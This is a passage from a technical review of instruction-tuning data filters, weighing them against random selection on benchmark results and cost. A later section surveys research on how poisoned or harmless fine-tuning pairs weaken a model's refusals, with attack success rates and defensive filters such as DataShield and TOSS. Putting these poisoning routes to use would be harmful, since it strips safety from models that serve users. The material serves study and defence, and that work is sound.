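| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Similarity, NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Four of the six filters that the researchers ran on both pools did worse with the larger one, even though a larger pool should help a good filter by giving it more good pairs to find. Selecting 10,000 pairs from 5.8 million keeps only the top 0.2%, so any systematic error in the scores has more influence over the selection.

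RDS+ performed best. It needs tens to hundreds of example queries from the tasks the model should learn. The model about to be trained processes each query and each candidate pair, and RDS+ averages the model's internal activations into an embedding for each. It then cycles through the queries, each time selecting the most similar remaining pair. Training on 326,000 pairs selected this way, about 6% of the pool, scored within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool.

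RDS+ had an advantage over a general rating filter because its queries came from the same kinds of task as the tests. Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. On the Tulu 2 pool, the average was still 50.4. But when they selected 939,000 pairs from the newer Tulu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with queries from the test tasks. The chat score rose, but scores on multilingual questions and reading comprehension fell sharply. RDS+ is therefore a strong choice for someone who can supply representative queries, but risky otherwise.

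In the largest experiment, random selection scored 47.5 rather than 44.5 when it took equal numbers of pairs from each source, as far as the sources allowed. Only RDS+ and one other filter scored higher than this balanced selection, which requires no model.

### Comparisons from 2026

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports results more favourable to filtering. Its filter selects pairs that make related instructions easier when used as examples in the prompt, and it kept 10% of either Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM. GPT-4.1-mini compared the resulting models with models trained on the full pool, where a score of 1 is a tie. The models trained on filtered data scored 1.22 and 1.17 with Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.26 and 1.31 with Mistral 7B. They also beat the full-pool models in 29 of 36 comparisons on nine other tests.

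The four rival filters, including IFD and DEITA, also scored above 1 in every case. If almost any tenth of the pool beats the whole pool, a random tenth might too, but the main results don't include a random subset.

The paper does include a random subset in a medical experiment, where the filter kept 30% of the pairs and beat random selection on all three tests with both models. Some of the random results are strangely low. Llama scored 71.3 on the medical part of MMLU after training on the full pool but 45.7 after training on a random 30% of it. Such a large drop on multiple-choice questions from using less of the same data suggests a problem with that training run or with the format of its answers.

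*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* includes both baselines and averages each result over five training runs. It trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already instruction-tuned, on 10,000 pairs selected from each of three pools. The scores average results on reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Pool | Model | Full pool | Random | IFD | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
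| Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | Llama | 47.2 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| WizardLM, 70,000 | Llama | 49.6 | 48.0 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| CoT, 100,000 | Llama | 40.2 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | Qwen | 64.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| WizardLM, 70,000 | Qwen | 63.3 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| CoT, 100,000 | Qwen | 59.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.7 |

The paper's own filter, which prioritizes instructions to which the model gives varied answers, came first every time. The seven other filters beat random selection in 28 of 42 comparisons. Among them, the version of IFD that uses a small scoring model won all six of its comparisons, and SelectIT lost all six. The seven filters won 23 of 28 comparisons on the Alpaca-GPT4 and CoT pools but only 5 of 14 on WizardLM.

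In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (November 2026) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 pairs in Tulu 3 and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. They reported that their filter beat random selection, the full pool and seven other filters at every size.

H-MSAE first trains a small network to describe each pair as a short list of active concepts. It then adds pairs that cover concepts the selection still lacks, giving more weight to pairs that DEITA's quality scorer rates highly. Each further pair about a concept adds less value than the one before. If the total value grew with the square root of the number of pairs, for example, the first pair would add 1, the second 0.41 and the hundredth 0.05. H-MSAE also limits how many pairs it takes from each length range, because the quality scorer tended to give short examples higher scores in this pool.

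The largest gains were on the three tests that use subjective judgements, which together make up half of the overall score. The six objective tests make up the other half. Someone who cares mainly about maths or coding can therefore expect a smaller benefit than the overall score suggests.

### How both kinds of result can be true

Some of the disagreement comes from whether filtered subsets are compared with the full pool or with random subsets. With Qwen on Alpaca-GPT4, the answer-divergence filter beat the full pool by 5.0 points, but random selection also beat the full pool, by 2.7 points. More than half of the filter's apparent benefit therefore came from using fewer pairs. Training on the full pools also took five to ten times as many steps, which may have weakened what Qwen had learned from its original instruction tuning. With Llama, the full pool beat random selection on all three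 datasets, so a comparison with one baseline can't replace a comparison with the other.

The size and variety of the pool also matter. Several of these studies test IFD, so its results with Llama models can be compared across pools. The random results from Ivison and colleagues are for balanced random samples.

| Study | Pairs in pool | Share kept | IFD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer Divergence* | 52,000 | 19% | 48.9 | 46.1 |
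| *Answer Divergence* | 70,000 | 14% | 50.2 | 48.0 |
| *Answer Divergence* | 100,000 | 10% | 44.3 | 38.7 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 200,000 | 5% | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| Xia and colleagues | 440,000 | 2% | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| Xia and colleagues | over 1 million | 1% | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 5.8 million | 0.2% | 35.8 | 41.1 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 5.8 million | 6% | 35.7 | 47.5 |

IFD beat random selection on the three smallest pools and did worse on all the larger ones. The studies used different models and tests, so pool size may not be the cause. Strict selection can't fully explain the pattern either, because IFD did worst relative to random selection when it kept only 6% of the largest pool.

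Variety is a more plausible explanation. Alpaca-GPT4 has one style throughout, so a filter can discard most of it without losing a type of task. In a pool built from many datasets, a filter that selects for one style can discard whole datasets.

How many pairs are redundant also depends on what the test measures. In the Tulu 3 experiment by Pandia and colleagues, many subsets of 2,500 pairs matched the full 50,000 on BBH. But on the coding test HumanEval, training on the full pool gave a score of 45.9, while the best subset of up to 12,500 pairs gave 40.2.

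A filtered subset can beat a random one on one test and lose on another. In the largest IFD experiment, the filtered model had a win rate of 57.4 on AlpacaEval, against 43.2 for balanced random selection, so IFD would have looked successful if a chat judge had been the only test. But on SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, the filtered model scored 17.0 against 87.9. Without SQuAD, its average score would trail by 1.9 points instead of 11.8.

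Finally, a single random draw is a poor baseline. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, scores from the five random OpenHermes draws spanned more than 2 points with each model, so a filter with no real effect could look a point better or worse than random selection.

Five draws are still too few for a conventional significance test on the averages. Even a filter that beats all five gets a one-sided p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17, in a rank test, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws. Xia and colleagues instead appear to have compared scores across all the tests together, and they found no p-value below 0.30. But their scores range from about 30 on IFEval to over 80 on maths. Differences that large would hide a real gain of 2 points, so their averages are better evidence against the filters than their p-values are.

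### Mixing scored and random pairs

Random selection and filtering can also be combined, as in the half-scored, half-random training sets of *Train on Validation (ToV)*.

ToV scores a pair by its estimated effect on a target dataset. If the model takes one small training step on a pair $x$, the loss on a target example $z$ falls by approximately

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) \approx \eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta, x),$$

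where $\theta$ is the model before the step, $\theta_x$ is the model after it and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping $x$ and $z$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so training on $z$ should lower the loss on $x$ by the same amount. Instead of training on every candidate separately, ToV trains briefly on the target examples and measures how much the loss on each candidate changes.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and pools of about 37,000 pairs from one to three datasets. ToV scored the candidates with 1,024 target examples and selected between 1,024 and 8,192 pairs. The researchers trained on every selection for the same number of steps and repeated each experiment ten times with new samples. They chose the learning rate that worked best for random selection, which slightly disadvantaged the filter.

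With 8,192 pairs, the half-random sets gave a lower test loss than fully random ones in all five setups, though the gain was small when the pool came entirely from the target dataset. Purely top-scoring sets did better than half-random ones only in the two setups where the target was Slim Orca, a collection of GPT-4 answers, and the pool included other datasets. Many candidates in those pools were unlike the target, which probably made random pairs less useful.

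These results measure how well the model predicts the target responses, not how good its own answers are. ToV, like RDS+, requires examples of the target task. Still, adding random pairs takes almost no effort, so it is a sensible default when the scores are unproven.

### The cost of selecting and the cost of training

Filtering can cost more than the training it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of scoring each pool and of training LLaMA-7B on the whole pool, both on hardware rented at about $8 an hour. The scoring estimates don't include the cost of training on the selected pairs.

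| Pool | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

IFD always cost more than training on the full pool, while DEITA was cheaper only for Evol-Instruct. Even AlpaGasus saved little. If scoring costs $a$ per pair, training costs $c$ per pair and the filter keeps a share $r$ of the pool, filtering saves money only when

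$$a < (1-r)\,c.$$

For AlpaGasus on Alpaca, this means keeping less than 19% of the pool. The original AlpaGasus filter kept 17.7%, which would bring the total to $15.43 at these prices and save 17 cents. Training on a random subset of that size would cost $2.77.

Scores can be reused, so anyone who trains several models pays for scoring only once. Training on 10,000 Alpaca pairs costs about $3, which is $12.60 less than training on the full pool, so the total savings exceed DEITA's $33.80 scoring cost by the third run.

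DEITA took 120 minutes to score 1,000 pairs in one setup and 2 minutes with a faster inference program. The table uses the faster setup and assumes that scoring a pair takes equally long in every pool, which may understate DEITA's scoring time for the longer examples in Evol-Instruct.

Some filters can't reduce the total training needed for a single run because they require training on the full pool first. Pandia and colleagues point out that this is true of four of the five difficulty scores they tested, and that one of the four requires training twice.

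Other filters become impractical as the pool grows. Xia and colleagues needed 5 to 7 days on eight A100 processors to run DiverseEvol, and about a week without a graphics processor to select 50,000 pairs with ZIP. They abandoned Nuggets because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

If a filter does improve the model, the alternative is to use the same compute to train on more random pairs. Ivison and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as much compute per token as scoring, and they trained for two epochs. Scoring a pair therefore takes about a sixth as much compute as training on it. If pairs are of similar length, scoring all 5.8 million takes as much compute as training on roughly 970,000 more pairs.

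If RDS+ selected only 10,000 pairs, scoring would take up about 99% of the compute. At 326,000 pairs, the share would fall to 75%, and the same total compute could train a model on about 1.3 million random pairs. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ started to justify its extra compute at around 326,000 pairs. Smaller scoring models also gave strong results, so using one could lower that threshold.

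### No test of a regeneration-based filter

None of these comparisons includes a filter that regenerates one half of a pair from the other, so they provide no direct evidence on MAIN's mutual filter or on checks that recover the question from the answer.

The methods closest to MAIN also use loss, but Xia and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and Pandia and colleagues all tested rules that keep the pairs with the highest loss, whereas MAIN keeps those with the lowest. The highest-loss rule usually did badly, but that doesn't show that the lowest-loss rule works. When Ivison and colleagues kept pairs from the middle of the range, the results improved but stayed below random selection. The improvement may not continue at lower losses, because those pairs include stock replies and copied text.

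MAIN's pool also differs from all of those in the larger tests because it consists of instructions written for existing web text. In most of the others, a person or a model wrote the response to answer the instruction, so a mutual filter has fewer mismatches to remove.

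## What filtering does to safety

Filtering can affect a model's safety in two ways. It may remove openly harmful pairs, such as a request for help with fraud and a response that complies. It also changes the mix of harmless pairs, which matters because training on harmless pairs can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Quality filters remove many openly harmful pairs, but not reliably. They aren't designed to protect refusals. Some newer filters are, and they worked fairly well in their developers' own tests. There are no known measurements of how well regeneration-based filters remove harmful pairs or protect refusals.

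### Openly harmful pairs

In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed openly harmful pairs into ordinary data and applied several quality filters, including DEITA and the version of IFD from *Superfiltering*. The harmful pairs tended to score low, so fewer remained as the filters became stricter. But the results varied between filters and datasets, and some harmful pairs passed even when a filter removed most of the data.

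In one experiment, researchers mixed 100 harmful pairs with 1,900 harmless ones from Dolly and filtered them with DataMan, a model that rates text quality. They then fine-tuned three chat models on the remaining pairs and gave them the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety test. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 1.13 before fine-tuning. The shares are calculated from the number of pairs left.

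| Pairs removed | Harmful pairs left | Share of remaining data | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, Dolly pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5.0% | 4.42 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 30 | 1.7% | 3.92 | 2.33 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.4% | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.6% | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 6 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 0 | 0% | 1.87 | 1.65 |

Filtering out the worst 30% of pairs removed 94 of the 100 harmful ones and made the model much less harmful. The other six stayed in the data until the filter had removed more than 70% of it.

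These scores can be compared only with scores from the same judge. Five models rated the same set of answers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.17 to 3.58.

Developers often run a safety classifier as well as a quality filter. Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged 87 of the 100 harmful pairs. If its misses were unrelated to the quality score, it would catch about five of the six pairs that passed the quality filter. It may catch fewer, because a harmful pair that reads like a good answer could be harder for both the classifier and the filter to detect. People can also design data that passes quality filters and still weakens a model's safety.

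### Fewer harmful pairs but a larger share

Between the 30% and 70% cut-offs, DataMan removed 800 more pairs, all of them harmless. Six harmful pairs remained at both cut-offs, so their share of the data rose from 0.4% to 1.0%, still well below the original 5%.

Filtering can also raise the share of harmful pairs above its original level. This happened with the *Superfiltering* method in one of the tests in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!*. The share rises whenever a filter keeps a larger fraction of the harmful pairs than of the harmless ones. Suppose a pool of 10,000 pairs contains 200 harmful ones, or 2%. A filter that keeps 1,000 pairs, 50 of them harmful, removes three quarters of the harmful pairs but raises their share to 5%.

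Whether this makes training more dangerous depends partly on how long the training lasts. If the model trains on every pair once, filtering reduces the number of harmful examples from 200 to 50. If it trains on 10,000 examples in both cases, it goes through the filtered set ten times and encounters harmful examples 500 times. Filtering could therefore increase the model's exposure to harmful pairs if researchers keep the number of training steps constant to make a fair comparison.

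The DataMan experiment gives only limited evidence about the effect of a rising share because it used the same number of passes through the data at every cut-off. The next table shows how much more harmful each model was when the original mixture included the 100 harmful pairs than when it contained only Dolly pairs.

| Pairs removed | Harmful pairs left | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
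| 30% | 6 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the six harmful pairs seem to have done some damage, since removing them eliminated the difference. On Llama 2, a difference of 0.22 remained without them, so it is probably due to chance. The damage grew with the share of harmful pairs only on Llama 3. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.13, not counting variation between training runs.

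### Reward models as judges of safe training data

Reward models might seem a better choice for selecting safe data because they learn from human preferences, which often include a preference for safe answers. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), by a different Li and Chen and their colleagues, tested this using only harmless data.

In one experiment, five reward models scored the same medical dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 4,000 pairs each reward model scored highest, and separately on the 4,000 it scored lowest. Training on the top pairs always produced the safer model. However, the reward models often disagreed about which pairs were best, and the trained model's safety depended on which reward model had scored the data. The experiment had no random set of 4,000 pairs for comparison, so the top pairs may have been no safer than average.

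In a second experiment, a Llama 3.1 model rewrote the answers in three datasets as structured text with itemised points, without changing their meaning. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the original and rewritten versions of each dataset, then tested them with 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 disguised by attacks. The rewritten answers led to fewer harmful responses in 17 of the 18 comparisons (three datasets, three models and two tests).

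On the medical data, for example, Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 4.4% of the plain questions before fine-tuning, 15.3% after training on the original answers, and 4.5% after training on the rewritten ones. The layout may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the rewritten answers also contained the wording of a safety-trained model.

A reward model that could identify the safer training data should have preferred the rewritten answers. Most didn't, as shown by the share of answers whose score rose after rewriting:

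| Reward model | Medical | Python code | Science and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| SkyworkLlama | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| URM | 14% | 8% | 36% |
| QRM | 22% | 12% | 54% |
| InternLM2 | 92% | 97% | 49% |

The paper concludes that reward models are unreliable. That is true for this purpose, but a low score for a rewritten answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A reward model predicts which answer a person would prefer, and a person might well prefer the original answer to a coding question. The reward models weren't trained to predict how fine-tuning on that answer would change another model's response to a harmful request.

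Some text that looks useless in an answer, such as the disclaimer "as an AI", may also make the trained model safer, and someone cleaning a dataset could easily delete it. A dataset about Singapore contained thousands of these disclaimers, which GPT-4 had added when it wrote the answers. When the researchers removed them from the rewritten dataset, the rate of harmful responses to plain questions rose from 3.1% to 39.3% for the trained Llama 3, from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral, and from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2.

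### Harmless pairs that weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary instruction data could make it comply with harmful requests. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for the harmless pairs that damage safety most. One of their methods uses a pair's gradient, the direction in which training on the pair would push the model's parameters. It flags a harmless pair as potentially damaging if its gradient resembles those of openly harmful pairs.

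The Dolly results in the DataMan experiment show the same effect. The researchers had removed the harmful examples and the refusals from Dolly, but training on the rest still raised the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1.13 to 2.25, Llama 3's from 1.28 to 2.74, and Qwen2's from 1.69 to 2.20.

When DataMan kept only the best tenth of these pairs, the scores ended at 1.65, 1.73 and 1.69. The apparent benefit may come from quality filtering or from training on far fewer pairs. The experiment didn't include a random tenth, which might have done just as well.

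Content classifiers help little here because the pairs contain nothing harmful to detect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that such pairs can evade toxicity detectors. Llama Guard checked 100 Dolly pairs selected with a method from He and colleagues and labelled them all safe.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that the damage can be severe. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with five passes over 100 random Alpaca pairs. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They gave the model the requests directly, without any special attack.

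These training settings were harsh enough to lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 pairs and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA, a gentler method that trains only a small set of added parameters, did less harm. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 pairs but 44.8% after 5,000, and MMLU accuracy barely changed.

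Guo and colleagues also tested whether a better choice of pairs could prevent the damage. They used two gradient methods, one from He and colleagues and one from a later paper by Guan and colleagues, to find the 100 Alpaca pairs that conflicted least with safety. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of three versions of Llama 3.1, two of which had received extra safety training. The table gives the attack success rates.

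| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflict, He | Least conflict, Guan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Selection helped in five of the six cases, but every model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. In this experiment, the choice of pairs mattered less than how the model was trained on them.

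After fine-tuning, the model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusing was still present in its activations, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless pairs, and 50 did so after training on 5,000.

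### DataShield

*DataShield*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a filter for harmless pairs that weaken refusals. It also starts from the finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but have become more compliant. The filter estimates how much each pair would add to this compliance:

1. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and records the model's internal activations for both.
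2. It subtracts the average activation for the refusals from the average for the compliant answers. The result, $v$, is the direction that separates complying from refusing.
3. It chooses the layer of the model in which the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart.
4. For each training pair, it calculates the score

$$s = \big(h(R) - h(R_0)\big) \cdot v,$$

where $h(R)$ is the average activation for the response in the pair and $h(R_0)$ is the average for the response the model would have written itself. A high score means that the training response lies further towards compliance than the model's own. To avoid generating a response for every instruction, the filter replaces $h(R_0)$ with the activation at the last token of the prompt.

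Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on Alpaca, using LoRA. They trained separate models on 1,000 random pairs, the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs and the 1,000 lowest-scoring pairs. They also trained models on a sample of 10,000 pairs and on the 8,000 left after removing the highest-scoring fifth. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
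|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.5% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Random 1,000 | 18.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest-scoring 1,000 | 51.5% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Lowest-scoring 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| All 10,000 | 21.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |
| 8,000 after filtering | 5.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

The scores clearly separate risky pairs from safe ones, and the smaller amount of data can explain only a little of the filter's benefit. For Llama 3.1, the rate rose by 33.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. If it rose steadily, removing 2,000 random pairs would lower it by about 7 points, but the filter lowered it by 33.

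The filter worked less well on Dolly, where Llama 3.1's attack success rate fell from 80.0% without filtering to 37.5% with it. The paper's other Dolly results from this experiment are doubtful because some rows are identical for different models.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the filtered models were still useful. In Dolly, the riskiest pairs were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long answers, while the safest were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given text, so a strict filter could remove many examples of the open-ended tasks that people want an assistant to do. A model trained mainly on short answers may also answer harmful requests so briefly that the judge doesn't count the answers as harmful.

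This pattern also suggests that ordinary quality filters could concentrate the kinds of pair that weaken refusals most, because IFD tends to select open-ended requests and DEITA's quality scorer may reward long, detailed answers. No experiment has tested this by comparing the refusals of models trained on IFD or DEITA selections with those of models trained on random harmless pairs.

### SEAL and token-level selection

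SEAL, an earlier method, trains a ranker to give each pair a weight. It adjusts the weights so that a model trained on the weighted pairs also does well on a separate set of safe examples, and then removes the pairs that rank lowest. In the DataShield tests on Alpaca, SEAL lowered the HarmBench rate to 9.5% for Llama 3, 21.5% for Llama 3.1 and 28.0% for Qwen2.5, all higher than DataShield's rates.

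SEAL is also much slower, taking 40 hours on two processors to rank 10,000 pairs, while DataShield took half an hour on one. LARF, which also uses internal activations, was the fastest at about 10 minutes. Its three HarmBench rates were 2 to 6 points higher than DataShield's, but HarmBench appears to have 200 requests here, so none of these differences is large enough to rule out chance.

Removing a whole pair also removes whatever was useful in it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore filter single tokens in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. Their method, TOSS, uses two reference models, one trained on harmful pairs and the other on examples of the intended task. For each response token $t$, it calculates

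$$S(t) = \log p_h(t) - \log p_u(t),$$

where $p_h$ is the probability under the harmful model and $p_u$ the probability under the task model. If the word "Sure" has a probability of 0.5 under the harmful model and 0.1 under the task model, it scores 1.61. If "Paris" has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, it scores −0.29. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and leaves the top 10% out of the training loss. The model still reads those tokens but doesn't learn to produce them.

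A simpler approach is to ignore the first few tokens of every response, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. When the researchers ignored the first five tokens, safety improved but performance on the task got worse, because many answers begin with the information the user asked for.

The main test used a pool of 90,000 ordinary pairs and 22,000 openly harmful ones, so it mostly measures how well a method handles harmful data. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI. TOSS-Pro is a version that retrains the harmful model on the most suspicious pairs it finds.

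| What the method removed | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Random 10% of tokens | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| 10% of pairs (SEAL) | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| 10% of tokens (TOSS) | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| 10% of tokens (TOSS-Pro) | 43.6% | 59.1% |

These rates come from a keyword search and may be too high, because a tactful refusal without a stock phrase can count as a successful attack. GPT-4o-style ratings of harmfulness don't have this problem, and the methods rank in the same order on them for Llama 3: 4.18 out of 5 with nothing removed, 3.02 with SEAL, 2.72 with TOSS and 2.09 with TOSS-Pro. The safer models didn't refuse ordinary requests more often. The false refusal rate was 0.95% with TOSS and 1.19% with nothing removed.

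The comparison with SEAL is less fair than it looks because SEAL could remove only 10% of all pairs, while almost 20% were harmful. Even a perfect ranking would have left about 10,800 harmful pairs. If harmful responses were half as long as the others, they would contain only about 11% of the response tokens, so TOSS could have left out nearly all of those tokens. The paper reports that TOSS also did better than SEAL at other removal rates, but it doesn't compare TOSS with an ordinary safety classifier. If a classifier caught 87% of the harmful pairs, as Llama Guard did in the DataMan experiment, only about 2,900 would remain.

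A smaller test used 90,000 ordinary pairs and some harmless pairs known to weaken refusals. The only results are win rates against a model trained on all the pairs, where 50% is a tie. On HEx-PHI, TOSS scored 55.8% and SEAL 55.6%. With 330 requests, the standard error is almost 3 points. Both methods may therefore have helped a little, but there is no sign on this test that TOSS was safer than SEAL. On another safety test, TOSS scored 57.6% and SEAL 51.8%. The evidence that token-level selection protects refusals from harmless data is thus much weaker than the evidence for DataShield.

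TOSS also depends on the quality of its harmful model. When the researchers trained this model on 1,300 harmful examples, Llama 2's safety win rate was about 70%. It fell to 56% with 1,000 examples and to 44% with 500, which is worse than using no filter. Two rounds of the TOSS-Pro procedure raised all three win rates to about 74%.

### Refusals under consistency checks

Yang and colleagues didn't measure safety when they compared filters in *MAIN*. They used AlpacaEval and IFEval, and the knowledge and reasoning tests in their main evaluation don't include harmful requests either. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* reports accuracy, win rates and relevance ratings, while Lee and Liang tested maths, science and coding. Li and colleagues also give little evidence on how the score-based filter in the original backtranslation paper affects safety. They show sample answers to sensitive prompts but don't measure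 how often the model refuses.

MAIN's experiments couldn't have shown a loss of refusals, because Yang and colleagues started from base models, which have had no safety training. Such a model has to learn to refuse from its fine-tuning data. Web passages contain few refusals, so most would have to come from the 3,200 seed pairs, which the mutual filter doesn't screen.

The following example is reasoning about how consistency checks would treat refusals, not a reported result. Suppose the instruction is "How can I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" and a model tries to reconstruct that instruction from each of three responses.

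| Response | Likely result of the check | Good training example? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for opening the door | Pass | No |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Fail | Yes |
| "I can't help you get into someone else's flat. If you think your neighbour is in danger, call the emergency services." | Probably pass | Yes |

The harmful answer passes a question-recovery check because it fits the request. The stock refusal would fit thousands of other requests, so the check would wrongly remove it unless it mentions what it is refusing. The check would also remove stock refusals of harmless requests, which is desirable, but it can't distinguish them from stock refusals of harmful ones.

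A filter that favors low loss could behave differently. Suppose a stock refusal has 8 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, and a response giving harmful instructions has 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. A filter that uses average loss ranks the harmful response higher. Using total loss instead ranks the refusal higher, because its total is 12 compared with 240, but this might keep too many refusals, including refusals of harmless requests.

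With IFD, whether the filter keeps refusals would depend on the scoring model. A safety-trained model assigns a refusal a much lower loss when it follows a harmful request, so the pair gets a low score, and a filter that keeps high scores would discard it. GPT-2 has had no safety training, so the request might barely change the loss, and the refusal could score near the top.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary filters remove refusals. *CAT-Translate* (2026), a paper on training Japanese-English translation models, reports that a language model used to translate text sometimes refused. A filter that compared the lengths of the original and the translation removed most of these refusals, because they were much shorter than a translation would be. These refusals were errors, but a length filter would remove refusals that developers want to keep just as readily. Necula and colleagues warn that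 their response ratio may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful. Stock refusals are very short, so the ratio may undervalue them too.

One way to avoid this is to keep safety examples out of the general procedure. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) did this because the language model translating its training data often refused to translate unsafe requests, which would have spoiled the examples meant to teach refusal. A safety classifier identified the unsafe examples, about 5% of the data, and a conventional translation service translated them instead. The same approach would work for a consistency filter if the classifier also separated refusals from compliant answers to harmful requests, since exempting both would let the harmful answers through.

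## Running a filtering trial and deciding whether to keep the filter

A filtering trial compares copies of the same model fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered pairs. Much of the useful work is checking what the filter keeps and drops before training. A few hours of checking can show that it keeps broken text or drops nearly every refusal, which a set of training runs may not reveal.

### Clean the pool first

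Duplicates, broken text and test questions should be removed before any filter scores the pool, so that every training set comes from the same clean pairs. Copies of a pair get the same score and pass the filter together, so the filtered set has fewer distinct pairs than its total count. Ivison and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their pools of millions of pairs. If a pool deliberately contains several responses to each question, the duplicate check should compare whole pairs, not just instructions.

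Simple programs can find most broken text, such as empty or cut-off responses and endless repetition. This check matters most for mutual-consistency filters, which tend to favour repetitive text.

Recent training recipes also start with checks that take little compute. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a pipeline that discards malformed examples, then reasoning with repeated phrases, then text that matches a list of political expressions. NVIDIA added the last filter after finding nationalistic narratives in some model-written data during audits. For instruction-following data, programs first check each constraint, and a judge model then removes responses that comply only superficially. The programs come from the IFEval benchmark, so anyone who filters this way needs a different test to judge the result.

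The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes checking the format and language of the data, then filtering it further by type. For reasoning problems, the developers check whether a program can verify the final answer. For everything else, a model rates helpfulness and safety, and the developers drop pairs with low ratings.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists six filters in order: licences and sources, format, accuracy in areas such as maths and code, mentions of other developers' models, repetition, and Chinese characters in English data. Each removed between 0 and 1% of most datasets, far less than the 90% removed by a filter that keeps the best tenth of a pool. The developers also removed or thinned out irrelevant topics, such as requests for images. They judged the effect informally, on test prompts they had written.

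The Olmo developers check for test questions last, after mixing their datasets. They remove a training example if it contains at least half of a test question's 8-grams (sequences of eight tokens), ignoring matches on stock phrases. But in a trial, researchers should run this check before drawing the training sets, and again at the end if they have rewritten or added pairs.

### Label a few hundred pairs by hand

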